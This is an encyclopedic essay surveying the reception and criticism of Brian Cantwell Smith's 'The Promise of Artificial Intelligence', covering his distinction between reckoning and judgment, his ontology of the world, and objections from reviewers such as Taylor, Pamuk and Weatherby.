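# Reception and criticism of Brian Cantwell Smith's "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence"

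## What the book argues

*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* is a short philosophical book by the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Smith argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are extraordinarily good at calculation, which he calls "reckoning", but that no existing approach to AI leads to "judgment", his word for a committed and accountable understanding of the world. Philosophers, political theorists, information scholars and AI researchers have reviewed the book, and many of them admired it but doubted parts of the argument.

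Smith (1950–2025) came to philosophy from programming. His doctoral dissertation at MIT developed 3-LISP, a programming language that let a computer reflect on its own operations, according to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam* (2025). He then worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published *On the Origin of Objects*, a work of metaphysics, in 1996, and moved to Toronto in 2003. MIT Press published *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* on October 8, 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for over thirty years, places the book "in the dark ages of AI". The celebrated systems then recognised faces, read medical scans and played games. Chatbots built on large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to produce language, were not yet in wide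 use.

### Two waves of AI

Smith divides the history of AI into two waves and asks what researchers in each took for granted about the world.

First-wave AI worked with explicit symbols and logical rules. The philosopher John Haugeland, Smith's close friend, named it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. A program that held the sentences "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" could derive that Socrates is mortal. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Scientific American that appeared three weeks after the book, Smith describes such programs as making long chains of inference over a small number of strongly correlated variables. This works only if each symbol lines up with some definite thing. The designers therefore needed a particular ontology, that is, a particular account of what exists. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*,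 quotes Smith's description of it: "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects exemplifying properties and standing in unambiguous relations". (Mesoscale objects are middle-sized ones, such as cups and cars.)

The approach broke down outside narrow domains. Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a program that might suggest putting an infected kidney in boiling water. This would kill both the infection and the patient, but a program that has only the facts its programmers typed in may contain nothing to connect the two. The programmers can add the missing fact, but then they have to add the next one. Taylor's 2021 review in the London Review of Books, *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, gives a subtler example. One standard medical terminology lists arteries under soft tissue, so it classifies an aortic aneurysm as a soft tissue disorder,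 which is logically sound but feels out of place.

Second-wave AI is machine learning, above all neural networks that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. These networks perform shallow inference over a very large number of variables, each only weakly correlated with the others. Nobody has to specify in advance what the objects are. A network that classifies an X-ray as showing lung cancer can also retain the tumour's density, contrast and shape, any of which might bear on the choice of drug. Smith thinks the second wave succeeded where the first stumbled because its systems work at a finer level of detail than ready-made concepts.

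### The islands of Georgian Bay

Smith's best-known illustration comes from Georgian Bay, Ontario, where he kept an island. He sets a map of the bay's islands beside an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water. On the map, every island has a clean outline, and the islands are easy to count. In the photograph, it is hard to tell where an island stops and the bay begins, or whether a given outcrop is an island at all. The number of islands depends on how much detail one decides to include.

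Smith calls the step from the photograph to the map *registration*, by which he means finding the world intelligible by taking it to contain particular objects, properties and relations. How people register the world depends partly on their interests, culture and projects, so two groups may draw different maps of the same bay without either being simply mistaken. Smith does not conclude that the islands are in the mind. He even objects to calling their edges vague, because he thinks the problem is that reality has far more detail than any set of concepts can capture. He considers this extra detail a fact about the world, not about human experience of it.

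For AI, this means that objects are "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs". First-wave researchers gave their programs the map and had them reason about it. As the London Review of Books piece puts it, AI still has to build the map from the information in the photograph, and second-wave systems at least start in the right place, with the photograph.

But they often lose this advantage at the last step. A network may represent an image or a loan applicant in great detail and then reduce it to one tag or one credit score. Hauser reports that Smith thinks this reduction to a few concepts repeats the first wave's central failure, with worse consequences because institutions now act on the output automatically. Smith also doubts "explainable AI", the effort to have systems explain their outputs in human terms, because such explanations would require the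 same reduction.

### Reckoning and judgment

Smith's argument favours the second wave up to this point, but he objects that both kinds of system manipulate representations that someone or something has presented to them, and that neither knows there is a world against which those representations can be judged. People read the output as being about tumours or stop signs, but in his view the system has no grasp of what the output is about. Smith uses *reckoning* to mean manipulating representations, however skilfully, without understanding what they are about. The word comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the seventeenth century that reason "is nothing but reckoning".

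Smith defines *judgment* as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and says it must suit the situation. By "dispassionate" he means fair and open-minded rather than indifferent, and he even speaks of a "dispassionate passion". He uses "judgment" both for the basic ability to take an object as an object and for what people miss in someone who "lacks judgment", which is something close to the Greek *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Keer found it hard to keep both senses in mind at once, and several objections to the book start from the difference between them.

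A system capable of judgment has to meet a number of conditions:

- It is directed at the world itself, and not only at the representations it receives as input.
- It can tell an object from a representation of that object. An ordinary computer copying a file to a USB stick cannot do this, since it has no way to distinguish that particular stick from "whatever is in the slot".
- It can tell what is actual from what is merely possible, and both from what is impossible.
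- It defers to the world. When its representation and the world disagree, it treats the world as the authority.
- It cares about these differences. Something is at stake for the system in how things are, so that being right or wrong matters to the system itself. Smith calls this existential commitment.

Smith illustrates these conditions with a cup of coffee. Suppose he seemed to see the cup on his desk leap two inches into the air by itself. He would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, that the drink had never been coffee, or that an earthquake was under way. Because cups do not do this, he would treat the appearance as evidence of a mistake and try to find it. Sometimes the mistake lies in the scheme of objects and properties with which he was registering the scene, and he must then replace that scheme.

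Smith does not think a better "world model", meaning an internal model of how things behave, would be enough for judgment. Any such model already divides the world up in some way, and judgment includes the ability to notice that the division is a bad one. He draws a comparison with childcare, which people entrust to adults because no list of instructions covers everything that turns out to matter. A child who has let a catastrophe happen may truthfully protest, "But I did everything you said!"

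The condition about caring comes from Haugeland, who drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Haugeland's much-quoted remark is that computers "don't give a damn". He gave this phrase a more exact meaning than a lack of feeling in an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), using science as his example. Scientists hold theories that rule out certain results, and they run experiments that might produce those results. Someone who did not give a damn when theory and observation clashed could not be a scientist, because the effort to resolve such clashes drives research. Usually the effort succeeds within the theory. When it keeps failing, scientists have a deeper responsibility to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Smith's coffee cup example has the same two stages, which are to repair the mistake and, if that does not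 work, to question the scheme.

Haugeland thought that without commitment of this sort nothing could be *about* anything in its own right. A sentence on a page is about Socrates only because readers take it that way, and Smith holds that the same is true of the states of present computers. He writes that "nothing matters to" these computers, though they represent the world in ways that matter to their users.

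### What Smith leaves open, and what he feared

Smith leaves open the possibility of genuinely intelligent AI, so his argument is not a defence of human uniqueness. Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (2021), notes that Smith is sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and states more than once that his arguments do not exclude such AI. Haugeland was more sceptical than Smith, telling Pagondiotis he was quite confident that computational machines are incapable of taking responsibility. Smith claims that nobody has begun to work out how to build a system with judgment, but he writes of a future in which people live alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures".

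Smith treats judgment as a standard to which human thinking should aspire. Cultures have built up this standard over thousands of years, and individuals often fall short of it. He also takes reckoning seriously, and expected the rise of computing and AI to be about as consequential as the Scientific Revolution.

Smith said he was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment. He was also terrified that reckoning would impress people so much that they would expect less of human thought and start to measure it by what machines do well. This second fear could come true without any machine making an error, if people forgot the difference between reckoning and judgment.

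To address the first fear, Smith would use a system that lacks judgment only if people are prepared to take responsibility for how it registers the world, the data it uses and each step of its inference. Hauser reads the book's main prescription as always keeping human judgment in the use of these systems, either with a person in the loop of an automated process or with an algorithm assisting a person's decision.

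### Four claims

The book makes one continuous argument that includes a claim about what the world is like, a claim about what intelligence requires, a forecast about AI, and a rule for when to use machines. A reader can accept some of these and reject others.

Smith argues that the world does not come already divided into distinct objects. He supports this partly with the record of engineering, which does favour him. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense as computable facts, had collected more than 24 million of them by the time of Taylor's review, without the advance in machine understanding that its makers hoped for. But engineering projects fail for many reasons. Haugeland, in the interview with Pagondiotis, stressed the difficulty of finding the relevant fact. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program must work out that the sizes of boxes and pens matter, and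 the number of combinations it might have to check grows unmanageably. It would face that difficulty even in a world of perfectly sharp objects. The failure of first-wave AI is therefore some evidence for Smith's ontology but well short of proof, and the claim must also be defended on philosophical grounds.

Smith's claim about what intelligence requires is harder to test, because no benchmark score can establish that a system cares whether it is right. A determined defender of Smith could describe any performance as very good reckoning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and another of Smith's friends, thought that current chatbots understand what they are saying in the same way people do. According to the University of Toronto obituary, the two men argued about it happily and never agreed. A clear example of intelligence without any stakes would still count against Smith, as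 would a system with nothing at stake that dependably did what he says commitment is for, such as refusing an impossible input and tracking down the error behind it.

The book forecasts that neither deep learning, nor any other form of second-wave AI, nor any third-wave proposal of the time would lead to genuine intelligence. Of the four claims, this is the one later events can test most directly, although how directly depends on what it means. If it means that such systems will never do work for which people need judgment, later systems can refute it by doing that work. If it means that they will do the work without existential commitment, it raises all the difficulties of the claim about intelligence.

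The rule for use needs another kind of evidence: how often machines and people go wrong on the same decisions, how bad the mistakes are, and whether the person responsible for a system can follow what it did. Error rates cannot settle the moral part of the rule. Someone may think a prison sentence should be decided by a person who can answer for it, even if a machine would err less often. The rule also depends less on the rest of the book than it appears to. A reader may reject Smith's view of intelligence and still want a human being to answer for what a machine decides, or accept his view and still let an uncomprehending machine decide wherever its record is better.

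## What reviewers made of its account of the world

The reviewers who discussed Smith's ontology mostly accepted it. They came from medical computing, chemistry, German studies and philosophy. They questioned how much of AI's history it explains, and whether the philosophers Smith relies on support everything he requires of an intelligent system.

### Aneurysms and soft tissue

Paul Taylor, whose field is the diagnosis of disease, applied Smith's ontology to medical records in the London Review of Books. He writes that people who build computer systems for doctors often see their difficulty as one of vocabulary. A program can apply a rule about a symptom only if the rule and the patient's record use the same word for it, so designers go to great lengths to limit the words clinicians may enter. But Taylor thinks doctors could agree on every word and still find that some words had no well-defined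 concept behind them, just as agreeing to say "island" does not settle how many islands there are in Georgian Bay.

Taylor's example is the aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the body's largest artery. Suppose a terminology includes three statements: arteries are soft tissue, the aneurysm is in an artery, and any disorder of soft tissue is a soft tissue disorder. The first is reasonable if "soft tissue" means everything except bone, and the other two look harmless. Together they put a life-threatening circulatory condition in the same class as a torn muscle. Taylor concludes that a rigorously logical scheme will always drift away from how people ordinarily describe the world. He takes from Smith the idea that people can live with such contradictions because they understand that their ideas are imperfect. The software lacks this understanding, so it derives the classification and continues.

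The maintainers of one such terminology, SNOMED CT, had already discussed the same case and interpreted it differently. Dewenter (2016), in *IHTSDO-731 (artf222308) Issues with Site, Review disorders of blood vessels and nerves*, a project paper for the organisation responsible for the terminology, treats the aneurysm as a modelling error to be repaired, one of several related errors. SNOMED CT also classified high blood pressure as a soft tissue disorder and diabetes as a disorder of the abdomen, because its policy was to give an endocrine disease the site of the organ that secretes the hormone, and the pancreas lies in the abdomen. The proposed remedy is to remove the misleading link and attach the disease to a better parent, so that diabetes comes under disorders of the endocrine system. Alan Rector and two colleagues, whose 2011 analysis Dewenter follows, wanted to keep the formal logic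 and use it more effectively, since correcting an error at its source usually repairs similar errors elsewhere.

If Dewenter is right, the example is weaker evidence for Smith than Taylor suggests. Dewenter traces the trouble to an ambiguity in "soft tissue", which can mean a category of tumours, a category of sites for disorders outside bone, or whatever in a medical image is not mineralised bone or teeth. Separating these meanings removes much of the puzzle about the aneurysm. Smith's islands are a harder case, because even someone who has settled on one meaning of "island" may be unable to say whether a particular rock is one.

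Still, the three meanings come from three kinds of work, which fits Smith's view that people divide up the world according to their projects. Somebody also had to recognize that the output was absurd.

The repairs have also proved hard to finish. Dewenter expected finding all the affected relationships to take a great deal of time. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (2024) examined how missing and mistaken links, confirmed by medical experts, affect searches of patient records. A missing link leaves out patients who belong in the results, and a mistaken one brings in patients who do not. Smith would expect errors to keep turning up, but so would anyone who has maintained a very large catalogue. The medical evidence shows that ready-made categories often fail, and in surprising places, but it does not rule out an improved set that works.

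One can also accept Smith's practical lesson without his metaphysics. An engineer can treat every category in a medical terminology as provisional without having an opinion on whether reality contains sharply bounded objects. *A flexible, sloppy blob?* examines the metaphysics of his 1996 book as a possible foundation for applied ontology, the branch of AI that builds classification schemes. Other philosophers had defended analytic metaphysics as a useful basis for that work. The paper concludes that Smith's project could not support the stronger claim that such metaphysics is useful *as metaphysics*.

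### The case for going back to symbols

Taylor reviewed Smith's book alongside *Rebooting AI*, by Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus and Davis agree with Smith that machine learning falls short of general intelligence, but they think the solution is symbolic logic, the method whose failure Smith sets out to explain.

A program can learn from statistics that "car" and "automobile" appear in similar contexts, and so find documents about one when somebody searches for the other. Marcus and Davis argue that this is knowledge of how people use the word, and that understanding it also takes some knowledge of cars. Taylor gives a pair of sentences of the kind that Cyc, a project to write down common sense as facts, was meant to handle. If the police arrested the protesters because "they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated",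 it refers to the protesters. The grammar is the same in both, so readers rely on what they know about how police and protesters tend to behave.

As Taylor observes, Smith's argument works best with complicated visual scenes, while Marcus and Davis concentrate on language. This may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody has divided up the contents of an aerial photograph before a program receives it, so symbols seem hopeless as a starting point for interpreting it. They seem quite natural for interpreting a sentence, because the speaker has already done much of the dividing by putting it into words.

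Taylor finds it hard to accept that symbolic reasoning, after decades of failure, is the only way forward. Marcus and Davis concede that Cyc was a disappointment, but they cannot explain how a new attempt would succeed, beyond advising researchers to think carefully about a few key concepts. Taylor describes how Cyc's engineers represented Martin Luther burning a papal bull. They had to distinguish the social event that Luther's followers attended from the combustion, and the document from the papal authority that was symbolically burned with it. He also doubts that everyone would agree on the facts such a project records, because people differ a good deal over what counts as common sense about, for example, police and protesters.

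In 2021 Taylor noted, in support of Marcus and Davis, that statistical models still had trouble putting together the meaning of long passages. Language models have since largely overcome this, mainly through training on far more text and without a return to hand-written facts. This progress fits Smith's account of why the first wave failed better than it fits theirs.

But the success of machine learning supports only part of what Smith wants to conclude. He takes it as evidence against Descartes's view that understanding must rest on "clear and distinct" ideas. It is good evidence that a system can start without such ideas. It is much weaker evidence about what exists, because a network that begins with pixels might do well precisely by discovering objects that were there all along. Smith's conclusions about the world therefore need a separate argument from those about how intelligence works.

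Taylor considers a third approach, the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Arrows connect variables such as obesity and diabetes, so that a researcher can reason about what would happen if one changed. Taylor places the diagrams halfway between symbolic AI and machine learning. They work well for a question like whether smoking causes cancer, where the concepts are clear and the data reliable. But somebody still has to choose the variables, and Taylor thinks Smith has identified a real gap here, since the diagrams do nothing to connect the data with the messier world it came from.

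Taylor is less sure about Smith's further demand that an intelligent system be aware of its relationship to the world. A computer can play superhuman chess without knowing what chess is, or even that there is a world. Taylor asks whether this makes its behaviour unintelligent, and suggests that Smith may be asking too much.

### Heidegger, Haugeland and Dreyfus

That demand comes from the philosophical tradition of Heidegger, who held that people find themselves already involved in situations where things matter, rather than first observing a neutral world and then attaching meanings to it. He called this "being-in-the-world". The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the idea to criticize the AI programs of the 1960s, arguing that meaning depends on context and that the programs had only rigid symbols without context. Haugeland also drew on Heidegger for his account of commitment, and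 Smith dedicated *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* to Haugeland.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, writing in the Oxonian Review in 2020, describes Smith's conditions on intelligence as quasi-existentialist. She says that he, like Dreyfus and Haugeland, tries to free Heidegger's insights from Heidegger's daunting vocabulary and use them to interpret developments in computing. But she says Smith's reading also adds ethical content whose origin in Heidegger's texts is not obvious.

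This matters because much of the book's argument depends on the ethical content. *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* quotes Smith as saying that a person who lacks judgment fails to uphold "the highest principles of justice and humanity". Haugeland's main example of commitment was the scientist who cannot ignore a clash between theory and observation. A scientist could meet that standard and still treat everybody in the laboratory badly. Commitment to getting things right may be part of ethical judgment, but Smith needs a further argument to show that the first leads to the second. Krishnan's remark means that Smith cannot use Heidegger to support his idea, though the idea may still be correct.

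Smith also departs from the tradition in how he understands the richness of the world. Phenomenologists, the philosophers who study experience as people live it, noticed sooner than logicians how much escapes clear concepts. Keer finds it interesting that Smith thinks this has misled people into regarding the richness as a feature of inner experience, when any theory of rationality must deal with it. Smith therefore wants to keep the word "rationality" for successful reasoning of every kind. Keer is not persuaded that this is an improvement, because she still wants a word for formal, systematic thinking.

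Shorter reviews appeared in information science and related fields. T. D. Wilson, the editor of Information Research, called the book well written and readable on a difficult topic. He sympathised with Smith's complaint that computer scientists give their own meanings to words such as "semantics", but said Smith does something similar. Wilson had to look up "imbricated", which Smith uses for overlapping ideas. He also wondered whether any of the large technology companies would want to build a machine that stood up for the truth. Karamjit Gill (2020) wrote a two-page review in the journal AI & Society.

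### Does a machine need a body?

Joshua Schrier, a chemist at Fordham University who found the book "engaging and conversational", makes the point about commitment more concrete. A program may label some pixels "cat", but Schrier imagines an agent that refuses to apply the label because the animal would then be eaten, and that also knows and cares that its refusal may offend the host or leave somebody hungry. He reads Smith as saying that every living creature has some commitment to the world, since a creature that gets the world badly wrong may die. He therefore suggests that what AI lacks may be a body to suffer the consequences, rather than the brains to make a decision.

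Between his chapters on the two waves of AI, Smith has a short one on the "4E" movement, which treats thinking as embodied, embedded, extended and enacted, and explains intelligence through a creature's body and its dealings with its surroundings. Smith considers the movement important but not enough, and he shows why with an example, quoted by Keer, of a computer copying a file to a USB stick. If a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, the computer copies the file to the wrong one, even though it is in direct physical contact with a stick the whole time. At that moment, nothing in its immediate physical surroundings need show that anything has changed.

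A computer that checks a stick's serial number, as many can, is still looking for whatever stick fits a description, and the trickster could copy the number too. A perfect copy could also fool a person, but Smith holds that the person, unlike the computer, understands that there was a particular stick and that this one might not be it.

Smith concludes that an intelligent system needs representation, because representation lets it be answerable to things beyond its immediate physical reach. Keer calls this Smith's idea of the "middle distance". A representation has to be detached enough from its surroundings to be about something absent, but connected enough to be about that thing. Better sensors or a robot's limbs would give a system more contact with the world, but would not provide this by themselves.

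Schrier, however, means a body that can be hurt, while the 4E researchers were mostly interested in bodies that act and perceive. Such a body might give a system something at stake, and Smith does require a system with judgment to be committed to its own existence. But he also requires it to be committed to "the integrity of the world as world", and fear of injury does not obviously lead to that commitment. An animal may have everything to lose from a mistake and never ask whether its way of dividing up the world is a good one. So a vulnerable body might meet part of one of Smith's conditions, and Smith does not claim that only such a body could. Schrier's closing summary is closer to the book. He says that AI research has not tried to create an understanding of objects, or an agent really involved in a shared world.

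It is harder to say what would meet the remaining conditions. Keer found the middle distance fairly specific, but she could not tell whether other parts of the account described a mechanism or were placeholders for a future theory. This is a substantial problem for anyone who wants to use the book as a guide to building something. The USB example identifies an ability that a computer lacks, but not what sort of system would have it.

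### Boundaries that did not hold

In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Leif Weatherby, who teaches German and directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, calls the book "by far the most compelling philosophical account of the new AI". He thinks Smith's question about what these systems understand has become necessary because neural networks can do so much more than their predecessors. He also highlights Smith's explanation that the first wave of AI rested on the mistaken assumption that reasoning begins only after perception has neutrally delivered the objects.

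Weatherby traces this approach to two earlier critics, Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum. He says Smith's contrast between people, who depend on context, and machines, which depend on input, comes from Dreyfus. Weizenbaum wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was horrified when his secretary came to trust it as a therapist. He campaigned to limit computers to tasks that need only calculation, and his 1976 book is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

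Weatherby objects that machine learning has passed every limit such critics set for it without acquiring the awareness they said it lacked. He discusses programs that supposedly read emotions from faces, which companies and governments have used in hiring, schools and airports. Knowing that such a program doesn't understand anger does not help a traveller it flags as angry. Weatherby thinks greater accuracy would not solve the problem, because the programs would still be used to centralise markets and control labour. He wants criticism of AI to become political and mathematical as well as philosophical. His model is Justin Joque's *Revolutionary Mathematics*, which argues that neural networks test expectations only against more data and so never reach an outside world. This is close to Smith's complaint that they do not defer to the world, though Joque draws on Marx to reach it.

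Smith expected and feared the spread of these systems, so it is not evidence against his ontology. It does give reason to doubt that a clear philosophical distinction will keep machines out of places where they do not belong, and Smith's rule for use has to work in those places.

Tim Crane, a philosopher at Central European University, raises a related worry about philosophers' predictions in *Computers don't give a damn* (2020), his review of the book for the Times Literary Supplement. The title is Haugeland's phrase. Crane opens, in a passage excerpted by RealClearBooks, with two statements from 1965. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Dreyfus said that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Simon was wrong, though Crane allows that he may have been wrong only about the timing. Dreyfus's claim was true when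 he made it but soon became false, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Dreyfus may well have been right that the programs of 1965 had no grasp of a situation, but chess turned out not to require one. A correct explanation of why some machines failed can therefore be a poor guide to what later machines will do, which limits how much the favourable reviews support Smith. Taylor's terminology and Cyc both concern categories that people wrote down in advance. They help explain why systems built on such categories ran into trouble, but they can't show that the same will happen to systems that work out their own categories, as Smith says the second wave has begun to do. Any argument that those systems are limited has to come from his claim about judgment.

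## Objections to the line between reckoning and judgment

Smith's rule for using machines works only if people can tell judgment from reckoning. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk gave the fullest criticism of this part of the book in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (2023), an essay for the journal Ethics & International Affairs. She calls Smith's account of judgment "elegant and moving" and accepts that it may describe genuine intelligence well. But she doubts that people can use it to choose which decisions to give to a machine.

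### Which tasks need judgment?

Pamuk points out that Smith warns against giving machines work that requires judgment but never says how to recognise such work. In many jobs, people's reasoning is already closer to reckoning than to judgment. And some tasks may seem like reckoning only after a machine does them well, in which case the line would shift as the technology improved and could not be used to limit it.

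Smith knew that his account of the line was incomplete. In a passage Mitchell quotes, the book calls for a "carefully delineated map" of which kinds of work require which kinds of capacity. A litigator who commented on Mitchell's essay wrote that law firms already use reckoning tools on problems that need judgment, and that nobody has a map to show them when they have crossed the line. The comment mentions court filings that cite cases the software had made up. That example supports the objection less than it seems to, because a firm can check its citations without any theory of judgment.

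In an interview, U of T Magazine's *The Limits of AI*, Smith said that a machine should calculate pi to a million decimals and a person should teach ethics to schoolchildren. He called reading an X-ray "tricky", and thought it might soon be best for a machine to classify the image and for an experienced physician to work out what it means for the patient's life and recommend a treatment. This is his best answer to Pamuk, because it divides the work within a task instead of assigning the whole task to a machine or a person. He also worried about the shift she noticed, but he saw it as a mistake, in which people lower the bar by redefining a job such as teaching as whatever part of it a machine can do. Both descriptions could be right about different jobs, since people who decide that a skill was only pattern recognition may have learned something about it or forgotten part of it.

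In a review of Smith's book alongside Mark Coeckelbergh's *The Political Philosophy of AI*, Pamuk suggests a way to fill the gap. Coeckelbergh draws on a tradition, running from Aristotle to Hannah Arendt, in which people develop judgment by dealing with fellow citizens and imagining how things look to them. Pamuk derives from this the criterion that political decisions need judgment, while reckoning is enough for purely technical ones. Coeckelbergh does not state this criterion himself.

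The criterion is useful for decisions that only look technical. A hospital, for example, must choose how suspicious a scan has to be before its software flags it. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for biopsies, so somebody has to decide how to trade one harm against the other. But the criterion also misclassifies some tasks. Counting votes is part of politics, yet a machine can do it. Childcare is not political in Arendt's sense, but it is Smith's own example of work that no list of instructions can cover. Pamuk also reports Coeckelbergh's view that the issues AI raises are almost always political. If so, most decisions involving AI would need judgment, and the criterion would do little to distinguish between them.

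*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which is about organisations, offers a more promising division, separating four functions within a decision. Prediction is working out what is likely to happen, and evaluation is working out how a case performs against some criterion. Judgement is deciding which grounds matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation is deciding whether those grounds are good enough to act on. A system can correctly find that a proposal satisfies a rubric without showing that the rubric captures what the organisation should care about. This division fits Smith's answer about X-rays better than the political criterion does. But somebody still has to notice when the rubric leaves out something important, and Smith does not say how to tell in advance when it will.

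### When people lack judgment

Smith's definition of judgment sets a high standard, and people often fail to meet it. Pamuk thinks this weakens the case for always keeping a person involved. Smith's own answer is that judgment is an ideal. He agrees that public discourse falls short of it, but takes people's complaints about this as evidence that they have not yet forgotten the norm.

Pamuk finds this "hardly reassuring". A norm can survive even as fewer people live up to it, and someone subject to an official's bad decision isn't helped by the official's ability to make a good one. She wants to know how often people exercise judgment well, what happens when they don't, and whether the results are worse than when a machine decides. She thinks the choice between a person and a machine should depend on how likely each is to go wrong and on the consequences.

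In an invented example, a person makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, and each error does 1 unit of damage. A machine makes the same decisions with 20 errors. Nineteen of these do 1 unit of damage each, and the other does X. The person's errors do 50 units of damage in total and the machine's do 19 + X, so the machine does better only if X is below 31. If X is 100, the machine makes fewer than half as many errors as the person but does more than twice as much damage.

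The comparison between the machine and the person therefore depends on rare, severe errors, which are also the hardest to measure. If the machine makes a severe error on average once in 1,000 decisions, a trial of 1,000 decisions has about a 37% chance of containing none. The testers would then see roughly 19 minor errors from the machine against the person's 50, and would approve the machine.

The figures favor Smith in one respect, because they assume the person never makes a serious error. If one of the person's 50 errors did Y units of harm, the machine would do better whenever X was below Y + 30. People do make catastrophic mistakes. They also do harm on purpose, and Pamuk wrote in 2023 that AI did not seem to do that "for now".

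Smith could answer that his theory explains the serious errors. Nothing in a program that recommends boiling an infected kidney would stop it, whereas a doctor who cares whether the patient lives would refuse at once. On this view, judgment might do little to reduce the number of errors but would limit how bad they get. Smith does not make this argument in reply to the comparison of error rates, but it follows naturally from what he says about rejecting the impossible. It would also let researchers investigate his distinction by comparing the worst errors that machines and people make on the same cases.

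When the early reviews appeared, people were far from having the necessary figures, as an example from medicine shows. Taylor describes an app from the company Babylon Health that asked patients about their symptoms and advised them whether to seek help. Family doctors enjoyed publicising its mistakes, such as telling a 67-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain that the cause was probably gastritis, which could be a dangerous error if the pain came from a heart attack. But a collection of embarrassing cases does not show how often the app was wrong. Taylor writes that the system clearly made errors, but that it was unclear whether it made more than people should allow. The doctors also objected that the company had brought it to market without the rigorous evaluation that new drugs require.

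Even with good data, somebody has to decide how many needless appointments are as bad as one missed heart attack. Pamuk partly concedes this when she says that treating the question as a weighing problem may show that she is "already hopelessly in the grip of algorithmic thinking". Her approach still needs judgment, mainly when people decide how bad each kind of error is and choose the cases for a trial. It does not obviously need a person to approve each decision afterwards. Accepting this would be a real concession for Smith, because his rule requires people to take responsibility for every step of a system's inference.

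The information scholar Elliott Hauser notes that racism and sexism existed in people long before they appeared in algorithms. He asks whether they too might be a kind of "conceptual collapse", Smith's term for what happens when a network reduces a complicated case to one label. A prejudiced loan officer also reduces an applicant to a category, so putting that officer in charge of the software could repeat the fault the officer was meant to correct. Smith can reply that his rule requires someone who takes responsibility for the categories a system uses, not someone who merely signs off on its output. This is a fair reading of the rule, but it means that having a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

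### A moving definition

Pamuk suspects that people keep redefining intelligence so that machines fall short of it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people saw feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and the philosopher Condorcet thought calculation was the basis of all thinking, including judgment. Once machines could calculate, people began to dismiss calculation as mindless. In a study from the 1920s, fourteen experts defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking, problem solving, adapting to new environments and learning. Pamuk thinks AI now does all of these impressively and that newer definitions stress whatever it can't yet do. Weatherby similarly complains about limits that machine learning has already passed.

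The condition Smith stresses most is older than this explanation suggests. Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn comes from his essay *Understanding natural language* (1979), published eighteen years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov and forty years before Smith's book. Nobody could have invented the condition to explain away neural networks that did not yet exist, so Smith's defenders can say that this part of the standard has not changed.

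Haugeland's remark had a more practical meaning in 1979 than it has now. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes on his essay, retells his story of a woman whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. "Very sheepishly", she let the jeans down and pulled the rat out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing, and that embarrassment makes sense only to a being with a sense of itself. On his argument, a computer would need such a sense before it could use language properly.

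Haugeland originally tied caring to something a machine would be unable to do. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) applies the argument to large language models. Lemelin grants that current systems meet the language challenges Haugeland described, but maintains that they still don't understand, because understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. The condition is worded as it was in 1979, but failing to meet it no longer predicts a failure to translate. Pamuk's charge therefore seems wrong about the condition and partly right about the evidence for it.

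Her second reason for thinking the definition contestable is that respectable philosophers have held others. According to Haugeland, the earliest expression of the computational view of thought was Hobbes's 1651 remark about reckoning. Hobbes would have seen no need for a separate faculty of judgment. Smith treats Hobbes's maxim as the starting point of first-wave AI, so he knows he is disagreeing with Hobbes. But the failure of the first wave doesn't settle the disagreement in Smith's favour, because he classifies machine learning as reckoning too, and machine learning succeeded.

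A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, may not need the line between reckoning and judgment. Pamuk describes the utilitarian as facing a maximisation problem, which a machine with enough data might solve better than people do, since people are often biased precisely because they are caught up in the world. She thinks some followers of John Rawls might also welcome an algorithm that applied his difference principle, under which inequalities must benefit the worst off.

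Smith (2017) had already written, in the abstract of a talk, that "ethical deliberation, as opposed to ethical consequence", requires full judgment. He can thus accept that a machine's decisions might have excellent consequences and still deny that the machine thought about ethics. That denial will not bother a utilitarian, who holds that only consequences matter.

Smith's ontology provides a stronger reply, though he did not use it against this objection. The data for a maximisation problem already depend on a choice of categories. Who counts as worst off, for example, depends on whether one measures income, wealth or health, and on whether one counts individuals or households. Each choice can favour a different policy, and the calculation cannot determine which choice is right. This shows that even a utilitarian needs somebody to question the categories, but not that whoever questions them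 must have something personally at stake, which is the part of Smith's definition that Pamuk calls existentialist.

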